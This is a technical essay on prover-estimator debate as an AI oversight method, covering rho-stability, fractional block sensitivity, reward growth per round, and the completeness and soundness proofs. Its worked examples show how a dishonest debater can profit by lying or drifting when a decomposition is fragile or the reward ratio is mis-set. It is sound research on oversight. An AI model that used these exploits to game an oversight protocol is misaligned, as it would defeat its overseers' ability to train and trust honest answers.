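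Bob can make Alice lose more points by starting with the truth. He opens with 1, and Alice receives her point. In each of the next three rounds, he says that exactly one subclaim is false, regardless of his earlier estimates. Each time, Alice has just called his estimate too low, and his new distribution makes the claim certainly false, so she loses his whole previous estimate, which is 1 point in round 3 and 0.9 in each of rounds 2 and 1. In round 0, the judge confirms a test that Bob estimated at 0.9, and she gains 0.1. Her total is 1 − 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −1.7.

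| Stage | Bob's probability, false opening | Alice's average reward | Bob's probability, true opening | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Round 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Round 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Round 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.001 | | −1.7 |

No Bob can push this Alice's score below −1.7. In each round with a split, he can at most make the claim certainly false, which forces an error of at least 0.1 into the estimate that carries over. His net gain is therefore at most 0.9 per split, or 2.7 in all. Alice would get 1 point from an honest Bob, so she gets at least 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. Denying the claim in the opening doesn't change Bob's total gain, because it saves him 1 point but loses him the point he would have gained in round 3.

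Alice has no easy defense. If she says "about right" in every round before the last, Bob can open with 0 and then give the true answers from round 3 on, and she ends with nothing. If she knew he was about to start giving false estimates, she could gain by calling them too high. But Bob is the follower in this game, so he chooses his plan after seeing her strategy.

The probabilities in the debate with the false opening are the same as those an honest Bob gives in response to the primality lie. In both debates, the judge almost certainly checks a small claim that is true. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones if both rely on decompositions this fragile, and they chose to reject both.

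### The definition of ρ-stability

A truthful Alice therefore needs an argument in which Bob cannot hide a large error among small ones. The condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues impose compares the errors in the subclaims with the error they can cause in the claim above. Let z = (z₁, …, z_q) be the true answers to the q subclaims, and let z′ be a set of answers drawn at random from some joint distribution. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* at this claim if the following holds for every ε > 0 and every joint distribution. Whenever

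P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i,

it is also the case that

P(M_D(z′) ≠ M_D(z)) ≤ ρ · ε.

If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable decomposition.

The definition limits only the marginal probabilities of the errors, not how the errors depend on one another. Bob supplies the joint distribution, so he can choose the most damaging dependence. In the test debate, he makes the failures mutually exclusive, because one failure is enough to defeat the claim and a second in the same draw would use up some of the allowed error without helping him. If each of ten packages failed independently with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one failure would be 65%. Making the failures mutually exclusive raises it to 100% with the same marginals.

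Stability limits how fast Bob can drift while staying consistent. Suppose his estimate for a claim is off by e and his distribution over the subclaims agrees with that estimate. At least one subclaim then has a marginal probability off by e/ρ or more, and Alice moves to the worst one. After d consistent rounds, his error is still at least e/ρ^d. For the test record, ρ is 10, which gives 1/10³ = 0.001, the error he reached. To reduce his error faster, he has to contradict an earlier estimate in the direction Alice has called, and she collects the difference.

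### What ρ is for common rules

When a claim requires all q of its subclaims to be true, and they all are, ρ is q. A single wrong answer reverses the result, and the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most qε, the sum of the separate chances of error. Bob reaches this limit by arranging the errors so that no two occur together.

Splitting such an argument differently does not help. If Alice divides the 1,000 tests into halves, then quarters, and so on, ρ falls from 10 to 2, but she needs ten levels. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, Bob's error could still shrink to about a thousandth.

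In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes read the 2025 version's stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The July 2026 definition allows these arguments but gives them the highest possible ρ, which makes Alice's guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), tiny.

The opposite case is a claim that needs only one of its q subclaims to be true, when all of them are, such as the claim that at least one of ten backups is intact. Here ρ is 1. The result changes only if all ten answers are wrong at once, which is no more likely than any particular one being wrong, so the chance is at most ε. If Bob opens with 0, he can stay consistent only by saying that every backup is damaged. His error therefore stays at 1 through this round and every later round of the same kind, and he loses a full point when the judge answers.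 In this case, Alice is safe even with equal weights.

ρ can be low even without much evidence. If a claim is true exactly when one particular subclaim is true, ρ is also 1, because any error at the top passes down undiminished to that subclaim, where Alice can attack it.

Claims decided by majority lie in between. If such a claim has five subclaims and all are true, at least three answers must be wrong to reverse the result. The expected number of wrong answers is at most 5ε, so the chance of a reversal is at most 5ε/3. Bob reaches this limit by choosing three subclaims at random and declaring them false. If he does this half the time, each subclaim is wrong with probability 0.3 and the claim is wrong with probability 0.5, so ρ is 5/3.

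With three levels of unanimous majorities, Bob can shrink his error far less than he could with the test record. If he opens with 0 and stays consistent, his errors are 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, so the judge's answer earns Alice 0.216 points, more than 200 times as much as before. But Bob can still succeed by opening with the true value and then drifting from it. With equal weights, this gives Alice a total of 1 − 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the rules also make the stakes grow from round to round.

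Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most of the scientific literature supports a drug, where two thirds of the studies do. Suppose there are 12 studies, 8 of them favourable, and the claim counts as true if more than half are. Bob can pick two of the eight at random and declare them unfavourable, which leaves six out of twelve, no longer a majority. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the claim always comes out false, so ρ is 4. The value is the same for any even number of studies divided in these proportions, because reversing the result means overturning exactly a quarter of the favourable ones. With an odd number, ρ is lower. If six of nine studies are favourable, for example, Bob has to overturn two of the six, and ρ is 3.

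That example leaves out a practical difficulty. Bob could not give a joint distribution for a whole literature in a single step, because a distribution over 12 studies already covers 4,096 combinations, and one over 100 covers about 10³⁰. Alice would have to group the studies and take a majority of the groups' majorities, which is less stable than a direct vote. With 25 unanimous studies in one vote, it takes 13 mistakes to reverse the result, so ρ is 25/13, or about 1.9. With five groups of five, nine mistakes are enough if three fall in each of three groups. The two levels together then have a ρ of 25/9, or about 2.8, which is the product of 5/3 for each level. Similarly, in countries that choose their leaders through districts, a candidate can win with a minority of votes if those votes are in the right places.

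The same rule can have a different ρ depending on the true answers.

| Rule | True answers | What reverses the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 | All true | Any one error | 10 |
| All of 10 | At least one false | Errors on all the false ones and no others | 1 |
| Any of 10 | All true | Ten errors at once | 1 |
| Any of 10 | None true | Any one error | 10 |
| Majority of 5 | All true | Three errors | 5/3 |
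| Majority of 5 | Three true | One error among the three | 3 |
| More than half of 12 | Eight true | Two errors among the eight | 4 |
| An odd number of 10 | Any | Any one error | 10 |

The first two rows matter a good deal when Alice is defending a "no". To show that a program did not pass all its tests, she needs only one failed package, and Bob can make that conclusion look doubtful only by being just as wrong about the package.

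### Fractional block sensitivity

These values came from case-by-case reasoning, but there is a general procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that the smallest ρ for which a decomposition is stable is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the rule at the true answers, a quantity already known in complexity theory. Standard software can compute it by solving a linear program, which maximises a sum under linear limits. Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, state it as follows.

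A *sensitive block* is a set B of answers that reverses the result if all the answers in B change and the others stay the same. Give every sensitive block a weight w_B between 0 and 1. Then maximise the total weight,

Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

on condition that for each answer i,

Σ w_B over the sensitive blocks B that contain i ≤ 1.

The weights correspond to Bob's lies. Let w_B be the probability that exactly the answers in B are wrong, divided by ε. Each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, so the weights of the sets containing any one answer add up to at most 1. The total weight is the probability of a wrong result divided by ε, so its largest possible value is ρ. Bob's probabilities must also add up to at most 1, but this does not change the maximum, because the definition covers every ε and their sum stays below 1 when ε is small enough.

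For a majority vote over five unanimous answers, the smallest sensitive blocks are the ten trios. Each answer belongs to six of them, so each trio can have a weight of 1/6, and the total is 10/6 = 5/3. For "all of ten", each single answer is a sensitive block with a weight of 1, and the total is 10. For "any of ten", the only sensitive block is the full set, and the total is 1.

A second linear program confirms that no other choice of blocks would do better. It gives each answer a weight v_i, requires the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1, and minimizes the total weight. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value. For the unanimous majority of five, a weight of 1/3 on each answer meets the requirement, since every sensitive block contains at least three answers. These weights add up to 5/3, so Bob cannot exceed 5/3. For the eight favourable studies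 out of twelve, a weight of 1/2 on each of the eight gives a total of 4.

Both programs also show that ρ lies between 1 and q wherever the result can change. If some block reverses the result, that block alone can have a weight of 1, so the maximum is at least 1. In the dual program, a weight of 1 on every answer always meets the requirement, so the minimum is at most q. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) shows that the measure lies between two older ones at every set of answers. It is at least the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap, and at most the smallest number of answers that settle the result whatever the others are. If nothing can reverse the result, ρ could be 0, but then the subclaims do not affect the claim.

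The word "fractional" means that blocks may overlap and share an answer. Counting only separate ways to break an argument can make it look much safer than it is. A group of five has room for only one trio without overlap, which would give a value of 1 instead of 5/3. Ambainis and colleagues build more extreme cases from stars, which are graphs where one point has a line to every other point. Suppose there are 12 points with no lines, and drawing any one of the 12 possible stars reverses the result. Any two stars share a line, so no two blocks are separate. But each line belongs to only two stars, so every star can have a weight of 1/2, and the total is 6. In a debate, Bob could spread a small amount of doubt over all 12 possibilities, even though any two of them overlap.

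ρ also has a more intuitive meaning. Kulkarni and Tal explain that fractional block sensitivity equals, up to a constant factor, the expected number of answers that someone must check to catch a changed result at least half the time. The checker knows what the answers should be, chooses at random which ones to look at, and must always accept if all of them are as expected. If any one intact backup is enough, a single check will do. If all ten packages have to pass, the checker must look at about half of them to have an even chance of finding the one that failed. So when an argument has a low ρ, a few random checks would reveal a false conclusion.

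### Two other meanings of stability

The analysis of voting rules uses a different notion of stability, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, considers a two-candidate election in which faulty machines misrecord each vote independently with the same small probability. The *noise stability* of a voting rule depends on how often these errors change the winner, averaged over all possible votes. If 1% of votes are misrecorded in a large election decided by simple majority, the winner changes about 6.4% of the time. O'Donnell also uses ρ, but for the correlation between the original and recorded votes.

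On this measure, a rule that returns yes only if all ten voters vote yes is far more stable than a majority. At the same error rate, its result changes in about one of every 5,400 elections, because ten random votes are almost never all yes and the result is nearly always no. But in the test debate all ten answers are yes, so the rule is as fragile as possible: an error in any one answer changes the result. Stability averaged over random answers therefore doesn't help Alice, who has to defend the true ones.

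*Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to what debate needs, because it also measures noise sensitivity at one fixed set of answers, but it still assumes independent errors. If the answers to five true subclaims are each wrong with probability 1%, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 times when the errors are independent, and once in 60 times when Bob has arranged them. Under independence, each additional error needed to reverse the result multiplies the probability of a reversal by another small number. When Bob controls the dependence, he can make the errors occur together, so redundancy only reduces the factor in front of ε.

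The term *stable debates* also has an earlier meaning, which concerns how debaters write down their messages. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* studies debates between two players with unlimited computing power, in which Player 1 argues for accepting a statement and Player 0 argues against. The goal is for the judge to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, chosen partly at random. A judge who reads so little will miss a flaw that shows up in only a few bits. Drucker therefore calls a debate system stable if, whenever the statement is false, Player 0 can force a transcript that differs in at least a fixed fraction of its bits from every transcript the judge would accept. The definition requires no such margin when the statement is true.

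Any debate can have this property if the judge is made somewhat more complex. In earlier constructions, players had to restate all the previous moves each time they made a new one, which roughly squared the length of the debate. Drucker instead has players encode their messages with a method that Braverman and Rao designed for conversations over noisy lines, which still works when errors corrupt nearly a quarter of the symbols. A short side debate then determines whether the players have followed the encoding. The judge's circuit grows only from size s to about s log s.

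Encoding of this kind does not improve ρ. If Alice writes her ten claims about the packages in an error-correcting code, the judge can still read them after some of the bits have changed, but one failed package would still make the main claim false. Drucker's property protects a message against corruption, while ρ-stability limits how much doubt about a conclusion can come from doubt about its parts. The two also help different players, since Drucker's margin helps the player who opposes a false statement. In prover-estimator debate, the truthful Alice needs stability, and Bob can hold a lying Alice in check without it.

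### Where the condition has to hold

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness guarantee requires ρ-stability at the true answers of every claim the debate might reach when Alice plays her strategy. She needs only one stable way to argue for a conclusion. If the same conclusion also has fragile decompositions, using them lowers her reward on average, so training should steer her away from them.

An argument can be more stable than one would expect from its rule, because stability depends only on the true answers. The earlier debate about benchmarks used a ρ of 2, the value for a two-out-of-three rule when exactly two subclaims are true. Since all nine runs had succeeded, every split in that debate actually had a ρ of 3/2. But the AIs and the scoring rule use a single ρ fixed in advance, so a developer has to choose one that covers nearly all the questions in training. The theorem still holds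 if the condition fails on a small share of questions.

The phrase "might reach" covers nearly the whole decomposition, because Bob can lead Alice to any subclaim he likes by being most wrong about it. If even one part of the argument is fragile, he can lead her there.

The primality question shows that an argument can be stable at its first split and fragile at some later ones. When x is the product of two large primes and Alice truthfully argues by intervals, exactly one of her ten intervals contains a factor. The claim that no interval contains a factor is false, and only an error about that one interval could make it look true, so the first split has a ρ of 1. The other nine intervals contain no factors. When Alice divides one of them into ten parts, she needs all ten to be free of factors, so ρ is 10, as it is at every split when x is prime.

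A single weak level also lowers Alice's guaranteed minimum, because all levels share the same ρ. Suppose a claim is decided by a majority of five investigations, all five agree, and each investigation is sound only if all ten of its steps are. The upper split has a ρ of 5/3 and the lower ones have a ρ of 10, so the debate must use ρ = 10 and a reward ratio of 1/10 in both rounds. Alice's guaranteed minimum is then 1/10³, or 0.001, the same as if every split in her argument had required all ten of its subclaims to be true.

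## Why rewards must grow each round

Stability limits how quickly Bob can shrink an error, but it does not stop him from profiting by lying. When all rounds had equal weight, the Bob who opened with the truth and lied afterwards pushed Alice's total down to −1.7 in the test debate, and to −0.2 when every split was a unanimous majority of five. He profited because an error about the subclaims can gain him up to ρ times its size in the current round but loses him only its size in the next. Prover-estimator debate removes this profit by making each round worth ρ times as much as the one before.

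### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concerns questions drawn at random from some collection during training. It requires one of Alice's available strategies to meet both the provability and ρ-stability conditions, each with failure probability at most γ < 1/2.

Alice then has a strategy that works against every possible Bob. With probability at least 1 − 2γ, the question is one on which

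Alice's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

The γ doubles because the two conditions may fail on different questions. If Alice cannot answer all the subclaims on 1% of questions and has only fragile arguments on another 1%, the guarantee covers the remaining 98%. The average is over the random draws within a debate, not over questions, so the guarantee holds separately for each question it covers. Alice may lose heavily on the other 2%.

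Bob can have unlimited computing power and can know Alice's whole strategy in advance. Her strategy is the honest one from the earlier debates.

### The proof

An honest Bob who knows all the answers leaves Alice with only her initial reward of r^(d+1), which equals the minimum in the theorem because r = 1/ρ. The remaining step is to show that no Bob can do better for himself than this honest one.

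Let ε_(d+1) be the error in Bob's opening estimate. For example, if the true answer is yes and he gives it a probability of 0.7, ε_(d+1) is 0.3. For each round k from d down to 1, let ε_k be the largest error among the marginal probabilities he gives in that round. Alice moves to the subclaim with the largest error, so when round k begins, Bob's estimate for the current claim is off by ε_(k+1).

**The opening.** Suppose the true answer is yes. The random draw matches Alice's answer with probability 1 − ε_(d+1), so her average initial reward falls from r^(d+1) to r^(d+1) · (1 − ε_(d+1)). Compared with honesty, Bob gains

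r^(d+1) · ε_(d+1).

**A middle round.** Suppose the current claim in round k is true. Bob's estimate is 1 − ε_(k+1), and Alice calls it too low. Let w be the probability that the answers drawn from his new distribution make the claim come out false. The average result of the rule is then 1 − w, and Alice's average reward is

r^k · ((1 − w) − (1 − ε_(k+1))) = r^k · (ε_(k+1) − w).

Bob gains the negative of this, r^k · (w − ε_(k+1)). None of his marginal probabilities is off by more than ε_k, so stability gives w ≤ ρ · ε_k. His gain in the round is therefore at most

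r^k · (ρ · ε_k − ε_(k+1)).

If the claim is false, Alice calls his estimate too high, and the same bound follows with true and false exchanged.

In the last round, Bob's estimate is off by ε_1, Alice has correctly identified the direction of the error, and the judge gives the true answer, so Bob loses ε_1.

Adding these up, Bob's total gain over honesty is at most

r^(d+1) · ε_(d+1) + Σ r^k · (ρ · ε_k − ε_(k+1)) − ε_1,

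where k runs from 1 to d. With r = 1/ρ, the product r^k · ρ is r^(k−1). At depth 3, the middle rounds then contribute

(r² · ε_3 − r³ · ε_4) + (r · ε_2 − r² · ε_3) + (ε_1 − r · ε_2) = ε_1 − r³ · ε_4.

The same cancellation happens at any depth and leaves ε_1 − r^d · ε_(d+1). The ε_1 then cancels against Bob's loss in the last round, and his total gain is at most

(r^(d+1) − r^d) · ε_(d+1).

Since ρ is at least 1, r is at most 1, and this total is never positive. Alice's average reward is therefore at least r^(d+1), as the theorem states. (In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' printed sum, the last-round term appears as +ε_0, but their total follows only if it is −ε_1.)

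Bob may adapt his lies to the earlier draws, but this does not help him, because the bound for each round holds whatever happened before it.

Rewards grow each round so that Bob can't gain overall by introducing errors. An error he introduces in round k raises his reward by at most r^k · ρ · ε_k in that round and lowers it by r^(k−1) · ε_k in the next. If r is at most 1/ρ, the loss is at least as large as the greatest possible gain. If r is any larger and the argument is as fragile as ρ allows, Bob gains more from each new error than he loses.

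Alice needs the provability assumption to call the right direction and to find Bob's worst subclaim. The stability assumption bounds Bob's gain in the middle rounds, and the judge's accuracy matters only in the last round. The argument does not depend on Bob's computing power.

Lying at the opening lowers Bob's reward by at least (r^d − r^(d+1)) · ε_(d+1), which is always a loss when r is below 1. A later lie may leave his reward unchanged. Honesty is therefore a best reply to a truthful Alice, though not always the only one.

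Brown-Cohen and Irving explain the growth more informally. If Bob lies at the top, eventually either he switches to the truth or the judge supplies it. If Alice has been truthful throughout, she wins that round, which is worth more than all the earlier rounds combined. This is why their version, which counts rounds upward, needs rewards to grow by a factor of more than 2 each round. With exact doubling, rounds worth 1, 2 and 4 add up to 7, just under the 8 at stake in the next round.

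The July 2026 version can use slower growth. For unanimous majorities of five, ρ is 5/3 and r is 0.6, so at depth 3 the stakes are 0.216, 0.36, 0.6 and 1. The first three add up to more than the last, but Bob cannot win everything at stake in those rounds. Suppose he opens with the truth and then declares the current claim false in every round, by picking three of its five subclaims at random and calling them false. Alice loses 0.216, 0.144 and 0.24, a total of 0.6. Bob's last estimate for a true claim is 0.4, so she wins 0.6 back from the judge's answer and keeps her initial reward of 0.1296.

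### The two drifting Bobs again

In the test debate, every claim needs all ten of its subclaims, so ρ is 10 and the rules set r to 0.1. The initial reward is 0.0001, and the stakes in rounds 3 to 0 are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Bob gives the same probabilities as before, and only the scoring changes. The last column shows what happens if the developer sets r to 0.5 instead.

| Stage | False opening, r = 0.1 | True opening, r = 0.1 | True opening, r = 0.5 |
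|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |
| Round 3 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.125 |
| Round 2 | 0 | −0.009 | −0.225 |
| Round 1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Round 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alice's total | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −0.6375 |

Against the Bob who opens with 0 and drifts towards the truth, Alice gets 0.001, the same as with equal weights. He stays consistent through the middle rounds, so their stakes don't affect him, and the last round is worth 1 point under either scoring. But with equal weights he would have lost a full point by being honest, so lying saved him almost all of it. Now he would lose only 0.0001 by being honest, a tenth of what he loses by lying.

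The Bob who opens with the truth and then lies in every round no longer gains by it. With r = 0.1, Alice's three losses add up to 0.1, and she gets exactly that amount back from the judge's answer. She ends with 0.0001, the same as against an honest Bob. Bob breaks even, and the theorem's minimum is exact, because this argument is as fragile as ρ = 10 allows and he chooses distributions that exploit that fully.

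With r = 0.5, the stakes still double every round, but that is too slow for this argument. In round 3, Bob gains 0.125 by declaring the claim false, and he loses only 0.025 in round 2 from the resulting error of 0.1. His next two lies gain him 0.25 and 0.5 and lose him 0.05 and 0.1. He gains five times as much as he loses from each lie, and his net gain from all three is 0.7. Alice started with 0.0625, so although all her answers were right, she ends with −0.6375, which is the lowest score any Bob can force on this Alice at these stakes.

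### Why the guaranteed reward is so small

Alice earns only her initial reward against an honest Bob, and the rules make that reward smaller than the stakes in any round. A larger initial reward for a correct answer might seem better.

But a larger initial reward also gives Bob more reason to deny the answer. Suppose the opening of the test debate were worth 1 point and the later stakes stayed at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Bob could open with 0, gradually move towards the truth, and lose 0.001 at the end, so Alice would receive 0.001 instead of 1.

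By the sum in the proof, if the initial reward is v, Bob gains at most (v − r^d) · ε_(d+1) over honesty, so a false opening can benefit him once v exceeds r^d. When the argument is as fragile as ρ allows, this Alice is guaranteed at most r^d, however large v is. In the test debate, r^d is 0.001. The actual rules set the initial reward at r^(d+1), which is lower by a factor of ρ, so Bob is strictly worse off if he opens falsely.

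The scale of the rewards is a convention. If a developer multiplied every reward in the test debate by 10,000, Alice's minimum would be 1 point, but the last round would be worth 10,000 points. Her guaranteed reward would still be tiny compared with the reward that depends on the judge's answer.

Rewards would not need to grow each round if someone could check every subclaim, because Bob would then be penalized for each false estimate as soon as he gave it. Guan and Hou scored Bob this way in their experiment, and they describe no weights that grow from round to round. In the original protocol, Bob's estimates are checked against the truth only in the last round, so the stakes in that round must be large enough to cancel his earlier gains.

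### Choosing ρ in advance

The developer fixes ρ before the debate starts, and the rules include no way to measure how stable Alice's argument is. The chosen ρ sets the size of the rewards, but what Bob can do without being penalized depends on the argument's actual stability. The table below shows Alice's average reward for different choices of ρ in the test debate, where the true value is 10.

| ρ in the rules | Honest Bob | Bob opens falsely, then drifts to the truth | Bob opens truly, then lies |
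|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.001 | −0.6375 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.001 | −0.1224 |
| 9 | 0.00015 | 0.001 | −0.0123 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 11 | 0.00007 | 0.001 | 0.0101 |
| 20 | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 0.0526 |

Setting ρ slightly too low is much worse for Alice than setting it slightly too high. If the developer sets ρ to 9, she earns about 50% more from an honest Bob, but a Bob who lies after a true opening can make her lose about 80 times that reward. If the developer sets ρ to 11, the minimum she earns falls by about a third, and Bob now loses about 0.01 by telling the same lies.

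The false opening is less sensitive to the choice of ρ. Bob gains from it when ρ is 5 but not when ρ is 6. A developer who tested only whether Bob opened honestly could therefore think that 6 was high enough, even though later lies still left Alice with a loss.

Choosing a large ρ as a precaution reduces what Alice gets on questions with much better arguments, because one value applies to the whole collection of questions. An argument built entirely from unanimous majorities of five would guarantee her 0.1296 at depth 3 if the rules used its own ρ of 5/3. If they use 10 to cover the test record as well, she gets 0.0001 from an honest Bob.

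Faster growth therefore allows arguments that are less stable, but it lowers the reward for telling the truth. The next table gives the guaranteed minimum for that reward when the rules use the right ρ for each kind of argument. The last column shows the highest rate at which the theorem's two conditions may fail.

| Every split in the argument | ρ | Minimum, depth 3 | Minimum, depth 6 | Failures allowed at depth 3 |
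|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5, all true | 5/3 | 0.1296 | 0.028 | 1 in 770 |
| Majority of 5, three true | 3 | 0.0123 | 0.00046 | 1 in 8,100 |
| All of 5 | 5 | 0.0016 | 0.000013 | 1 in 62,500 |
| All of 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Two arguments with the same number of parts can have very different minimums. At depth 3, majorities of five and "all of five" both end in 125 smallest claims, but the minimum is 81 times higher for unanimous majorities than for "all of five". At depth 6, it is about 2,200 times higher.

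The figures in the last column come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' equilibrium theorem. It shows that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if provability and stability each fail with probability at most 0.01/ρ^(d+1). This limit is so strict because Alice may earn only the minimum on a question where the conditions hold, but can lose a whole point where they fail. In the test debate, one such loss would cancel the minimum from 10,000 other questions.

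Raising ρ makes failures of stability rarer, since more arguments meet the looser standard. But it doesn't help with questions where Alice doesn't know the answers to her own subclaims, and the theorem allows fewer such questions as the minimum falls.

The developer's choice of reward ratio also affects how Alice argues. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that the ratio implicitly forces her to make arguments of a certain stability. If every argument she knows is too fragile, she can receive a negative reward even for a truthful answer.

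Li and colleagues made this requirement explicit by using ρ as their protocol's limit on sensitivity. The developer still has to fix ρ beforehand, but Bob can calculate from Alice's claimed answers whether a split exceeds it, so he can detect an argument that is too fragile as soon as she makes it.

### Depth and the unavoidable part of the cost

The minimum also depends on the length of the argument. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says the requirement combines stability and compactness, which trade off against each other. The formula 1/ρ^(d+1) quantifies this trade-off. A single split that needs all five of its subclaims guarantees Alice 1/5², or 0.04. Six levels of unanimous majorities of five guarantee her only 0.028, although each split is three times as stable.

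Dividing the test record into halves over ten levels barely changes how far Bob can shrink his error. It also raises Alice's minimum only slightly, from 0.0001 to 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. Nearly all of this increase comes from the opening, where the initial reward is now half the first round's stake instead of a tenth.

A developer who knew which levels were fragile could do better by varying the growth. The proof works as long as the stakes grow after each split by a factor of at least that split's own ρ. In the earlier example of five unanimous investigations with ten steps each, the stakes could grow by a factor of 5/3 after the upper split and 10 after the lower one. They would then be 0.06, 0.1 and 1, compared with 0.01, 0.1 and 1 under a single ρ of 10. The initial reward could also be six times higher. To vary the growth this way, the developer would have to know the shape of the argument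 before Alice makes it, which is plausible for a standard procedure such as a test suite but less so for an open-ended question.

Some of the overhead would remain under any scoring rule. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice either wins or loses, so the rewards don't grow. The chance of catching her in a lie in one debate can still be as low as 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid overhead of this order if the only way to learn what humans would judge is to ask them.

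This result applies to a checker that sees the entire decomposition and can ask the judge m questions. It assumes that every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the smallest claims are different. Whichever claims the checker tends to ask about, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion while mostly avoiding those claims. So the checker's chances of accepting the argument with and without the changes differ by at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.8 · ρ^d answers from the judge. For the record of 1,000 tests, that means checking at least 800 of them. For three levels of unanimous majorities of five, the bound is only 4 of the 125 smallest claims.

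## What a lying prover can earn

The completeness theorem guarantees a truthful Alice a minimum reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), but it doesn't limit what a lying Alice can earn. If lies earned as much as the truth, training would not favor the truth. For example, a rule that gave Alice one point for every answer would satisfy completeness but would not train her to tell the truth. The guaranteed minimum is so small that even a lie with a small reward could exceed it. In the test debate the minimum is 0.0001, so a false answer that earned 0.001 on average would earn ten times the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove a soundness theorem, which sets an upper limit on Alice's average reward. This limit falls as she gives more wrong answers.

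### The ceiling

For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size holds her to

Alice's average reward ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here x is a question drawn from the training collection, A(x) is Alice's answer, and L(x) is the correct answer. P[A(x) = L(x)] is therefore the share of questions she answers correctly. The average is over both the questions and the random draws. The allowance η can be as close to zero as one likes, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob.

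Suppose the arguments in a debate are majority votes of nine subclaims, all of them true, and the depth is 6. It takes five mistakes to reverse such a vote, so ρ = 9/5 = 1.8, and the honest minimum is 1/1.8⁷ ≈ 0.0163. An Alice who answers every question correctly can earn at most 0.0163 + η against this Bob. That limit falls to 0.0147 + η if she is right on 90% of questions, and to η if she always lies.

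The theorem requires neither stability nor provability, so it covers a lying Alice whose arguments are built from subclaims that nobody can answer, however fragile those arguments are. The parameter ρ appears in the ceiling only because it sets the size of the initial reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the true answers have no stable arguments, training may fail to reward Alice for them, but a suitable Bob can still stop her from profiting from false ones.

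### A false subclaim that nobody can find

In the primality lie, Bob spread his doubt evenly over Alice's intervals, and none of her calls gained her anything on average. The same strategy works whenever a claim requires all nine of its subclaims to be true, exactly one of them is false, and neither AI can do better than guess which one. Bob then gives each subclaim a marginal probability of 8/9 of being true.

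On any single question, all nine of Bob's estimates are wrong, since eight of the subclaims are certainly true and one is certainly false. Alice cannot profit from these errors because she does not know whether each estimate is too high or too low.

Now suppose that, because of how Alice builds her arguments, the false subclaim comes last in her list a third of the time across the training collection, and the other eight positions are equally likely. If Bob keeps estimating 8/9 for every subclaim, Alice can always pick the last one and call his estimate too high. That subclaim is true only two thirds of the time, so she gains 8/9 − 2/3, or about 0.22 times the stakes.

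Bob can stop this without finding any flaws. If he lowers his estimate for the last subclaim to 2/3 and raises the others to 11/12, Alice's average gain from any choice of position returns to zero. So Bob has to account for every pattern that Alice can exploit, but no others. The proof makes this precise with a concept from the theory of prediction.

### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it means for an algorithm to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient either survives or does not, and nobody can repeat the experiment. They proposed judging such predictions by whether anyone can refute them. Suppose a medical board receives patient files with outcomes that are either real or simulated by random draws from the algorithm's probabilities, and the board has to say which. The predictions are *outcome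 indistinguishable* if no test in a chosen collection can tell real outcomes from simulated ones noticeably better than chance.

In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, a test f takes a question x, a set of answers z to its subclaims, and Bob's distribution h(x) over those answers. It returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every test in the collection satisfies

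| E[f(x, z, h(x))] for true answers z − E[f(x, z, h(x))] for answers z drawn from h(x) | < δ.

The collection contains the tests that a small circuit can compute with a few queries to Alice's strategy.

Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of a population is certain to have some outcome, the other half is certain not to, and no efficient procedure can separate the two halves. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 1/2 for each person. They point out that their method can therefore learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. This could be a serious drawback for a medical board, but such a model is enough for Bob in a debate, because Alice cannot gain from errors she cannot detect.

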